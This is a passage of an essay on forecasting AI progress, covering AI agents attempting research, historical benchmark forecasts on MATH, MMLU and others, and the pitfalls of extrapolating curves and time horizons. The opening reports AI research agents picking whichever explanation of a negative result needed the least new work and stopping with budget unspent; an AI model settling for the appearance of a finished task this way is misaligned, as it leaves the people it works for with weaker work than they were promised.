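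The designer of a benchmark problem makes most of these decisions in advance by choosing the data, making sure that an answer exists and defining when the task is finished. In MirrorCode, for example, a failed test shows that the agent's program is still wrong. Here, a negative result could mean that the idea was bad, the experiment was too small or the question needed reframing. The agents had to decide which, and they usually chose the explanation that required the least new work.

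More feedback did not solve this. In about 15 rounds, the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. The cost of checking therefore does not fully explain the slow progress, unless the AI reviews were useless. Kirgis and colleagues cannot rule that out, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

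A second run on the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent harness, reproduced most of the failures, so a fault in one harness is unlikely to be the cause. Sol did use a real dataset with natural changes, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving little of it for writing.

The evidence is still thin. It covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some of the organisers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, and they disclose this as a potential bias. The organisers could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately restricted. Six days is also much less time than the original researchers had, although the unspent budgets suggest that time was not the main constraint.

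The experiment measured ability at only one point in time. Newer models or more computation may well improve the results, since trial runs without reasoning had produced much worse papers. Shadow evaluations can be repeated with new unpublished papers, and only repeated rounds with later models would show whether this kind of judgement is improving slowly or merely started from a low level.

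## Predicting when a benchmark will be solved

Predicting a jump in benchmark scores is a better test of whether people understand what drives progress than explaining one afterward, which is easy. Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters to predict the best score on particular benchmarks at a fixed future date. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, though some well-known forecasts overestimated it.

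### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on each benchmark on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) compares their first point estimates with the outcomes.

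| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (college-level multiple choice) | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasting contest began. Forecasters expected it to rise by 0.7 in log-odds, but it rose by 2.6. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecast distributions.

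The 12.7% forecast for MATH was far too low only because Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the forecast would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% until 2025, so they were still off by about three years.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said that without this limit his MMLU forecast might have covered the outcome, but his MATH forecast would very probably still have missed. Steinhardt had paid a separate group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without such limits. The group gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score would still be below 50.3% in 2026.

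The forecasters had little data. According to another commenter, the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without step-by-step reasoning. MATH's creators had found that larger models were barely better at it, and had written that substantial progress would need new algorithms. Minerva combined a large model with extra training on mathematical text and step-by-step solutions, so the creators were at least partly right about what progress would require, but knowing that a new method was needed did not tell forecasters when someone would find it.

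The following year Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a one-hour exercise in which his research group listed considerations, looked up facts, made forecasts, discussed them and revised them. These forecasts were much more accurate. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH outcome of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU outcome at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that just combining two existing methods would give 74.2%.

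Steinhardt also checked whether scores had risen for the reasons he gave. On MMLU, most of the gain came from a larger model, GPT-4, as he had expected. On MATH, he had named most of the causes but forgotten that larger models usually also train on more data. He suspects that much of the gain came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions. The researchers had done this only to make the solutions easier to split into steps, so a forecaster could hardly have predicted that it would raise scores.

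### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in a relevant field and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on earlier questions. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was a score of 80%. The superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55%, because they had not taken Minerva's result into account.

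The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

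Advances in language models led to all four results, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. The experts' record on the three benchmarks is not terrible, since outcomes with a probability of 20 to 40% are common, but the superforecasters' record is harder to excuse.

General caution about technology does not explain the errors, because the same participants were far too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

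Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is weak evidence about benchmarks because most of the questions concerned other subjects, and many involved slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark with regularly updated problems. No model had solved any of these without external tools when *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports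 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025.

The comparison is fair in one sense, because later problem sets can only raise the final answer. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous best models had solved one each, and three different ones between them. A model with a true accuracy of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The final answer is the best score across many models and several problem sets, which makes a lucky high score more likely. The experts probably underestimated progress, but five solved problems are too few to tell by how much.

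In April and May 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

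This pair is easier to compare because it uses the same measure, although the May figure is only a lower bound on the year's result. The experts' forecast looks like an extension of the long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes about 3.5 hours by December. At the rate that fits more recent models, a doubling about every four months, it becomes 6.4 hours. The experts also gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours. The two medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026, to roughly one doubling every three years, though medians from separate questions need not reflect any one person's view.

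Even people who follow the trend closely can pick a rate that is too slow. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised that because recent progress had been faster. By March, she thought her forecast was far too low and guessed over 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Her revision is still a forecast, and she doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to test it.

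### Forecasts that were too fast

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was unlikely to be too cautious.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
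|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but some of the starting scores were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 raised the scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, so respondents who knew about it had less progress left to predict. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast may also have been partly luck, since many of the problems later turned out to be faulty.

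Respondents who explained their high SWE-bench forecasts said that companies were working hard on the benchmark and that it suited reasoning models. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because it estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the tasks. The respondents may therefore have judged the models roughly correctly but overestimated the highest score the benchmark allowed. On Cybench, some respondents erred by ignoring the existing trend, and many by expecting companies to be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking.

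*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI speeds up its own development, also projected faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred. Commenters on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. One of them read the scenario's curve as projecting an 80% time horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, but the best model had reached only 1.5 hours by April 2026.

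Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compares *AI 2027* and extrapolations of METR's curve with OpenAI's data on its own research work. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either predicted. This is evidence against using benchmark trends to predict real work, but it does not show that the trends fail to predict benchmark scores.

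Overestimates may also be less well known than underestimates because slow progress on a benchmark attracts little attention. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from July 2021, a month before the MATH contest began, that found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

### Extending a benchmark's own curve

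The obvious alternative to judgement is to fit an S-shaped curve to the scores so far and extend it. Such a curve has a ceiling $L$, a growth rate $b$ and a midpoint $t_0$:

$$s(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}} \approx L\,e^{b(t-t_0)} \quad \text{while } s \text{ is small}$$

Scores from the early part of a logistic curve cannot determine the ceiling $L$ and the midpoint $t_0$ separately, because halving $L$ and moving $t_0$ earlier by $\ln 2 / b$ gives the same early scores. METR declines to fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because small differences in the early data lead to "wildly different asymptotes".

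Fixing the ceiling at 100% does not help much, because scores near zero depend on very few problems. Suppose a benchmark has 50 problems, the best model solves one of them, and a better model comes out six months later. The table shows how long after the better model's release the best score should reach 50%. Instead of the benchmark's own curve, the last two columns use a capability index that rises by 15 points a year.

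| Second model solves | Own curve | Index, slope 0.4 | Index, slope 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 problem | Never | 8 months | 16 months |
| 2 problems | 27 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| 3 problems | 14 months | 6 months | 11 months |

A forecast based on the benchmark's own curve moves over a year earlier if one more problem is solved. Even if the early curve were well measured, the forecast would miss a change of method like Minerva, or the bursts of progress that Ott and colleagues found after long periods of little improvement.

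A commenter on Steinhardt's first results suggested looking at how scores on other benchmarks had risen after those benchmarks were published. Scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A few such cases would have justified a much wider forecast range for MATH.

### Extending a capability index

A capability index takes its growth rate from dozens of benchmarks, so the predicted date depends less on one or two solved problems. But it depends heavily on the new benchmark's slope, which nobody knows at launch. The slopes implied by four recent benchmarks ranged from 0.1 to 1.2. With a slope of 0.1, the best score would take about two years, rather than six months, to rise from 4% (two of 50 problems) to 50%.

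The growth rate can also change, and Ho and colleagues call a projection of their index naive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a gain projected in October 2025 to take two years would take just over one. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, so a forecaster could revise the projection fairly early.

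Time horizons have a similar weakness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured over the first range would poorly predict progress over the second.

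Forecasters who use judgement can consider information that a curve leaves out, such as an unpublished result. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the tournament skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score months before the public. Combining a trend with judgement seems most sensible, but none of these contests ran all three methods on the same benchmarks, so the ranking is a guess.

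### When the measurement changes

A forecast can also fail because the test changes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of existing models using a larger set of tasks. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If both trends are extended for a year from the same starting point, the new one gives a horizon about 50% longer. METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026.

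METR changed the tasks again in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new set includes much longer and more open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's results as increasingly hard to measure. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours may now prove right or wrong depending on which set of tasks the Forecasting Research Institute uses to settle it.

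Whether a forecast is judged correct also depends on which results the question counts. The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the forecasting question excluded. A forecaster who correctly predicted that method could still have been marked wrong.
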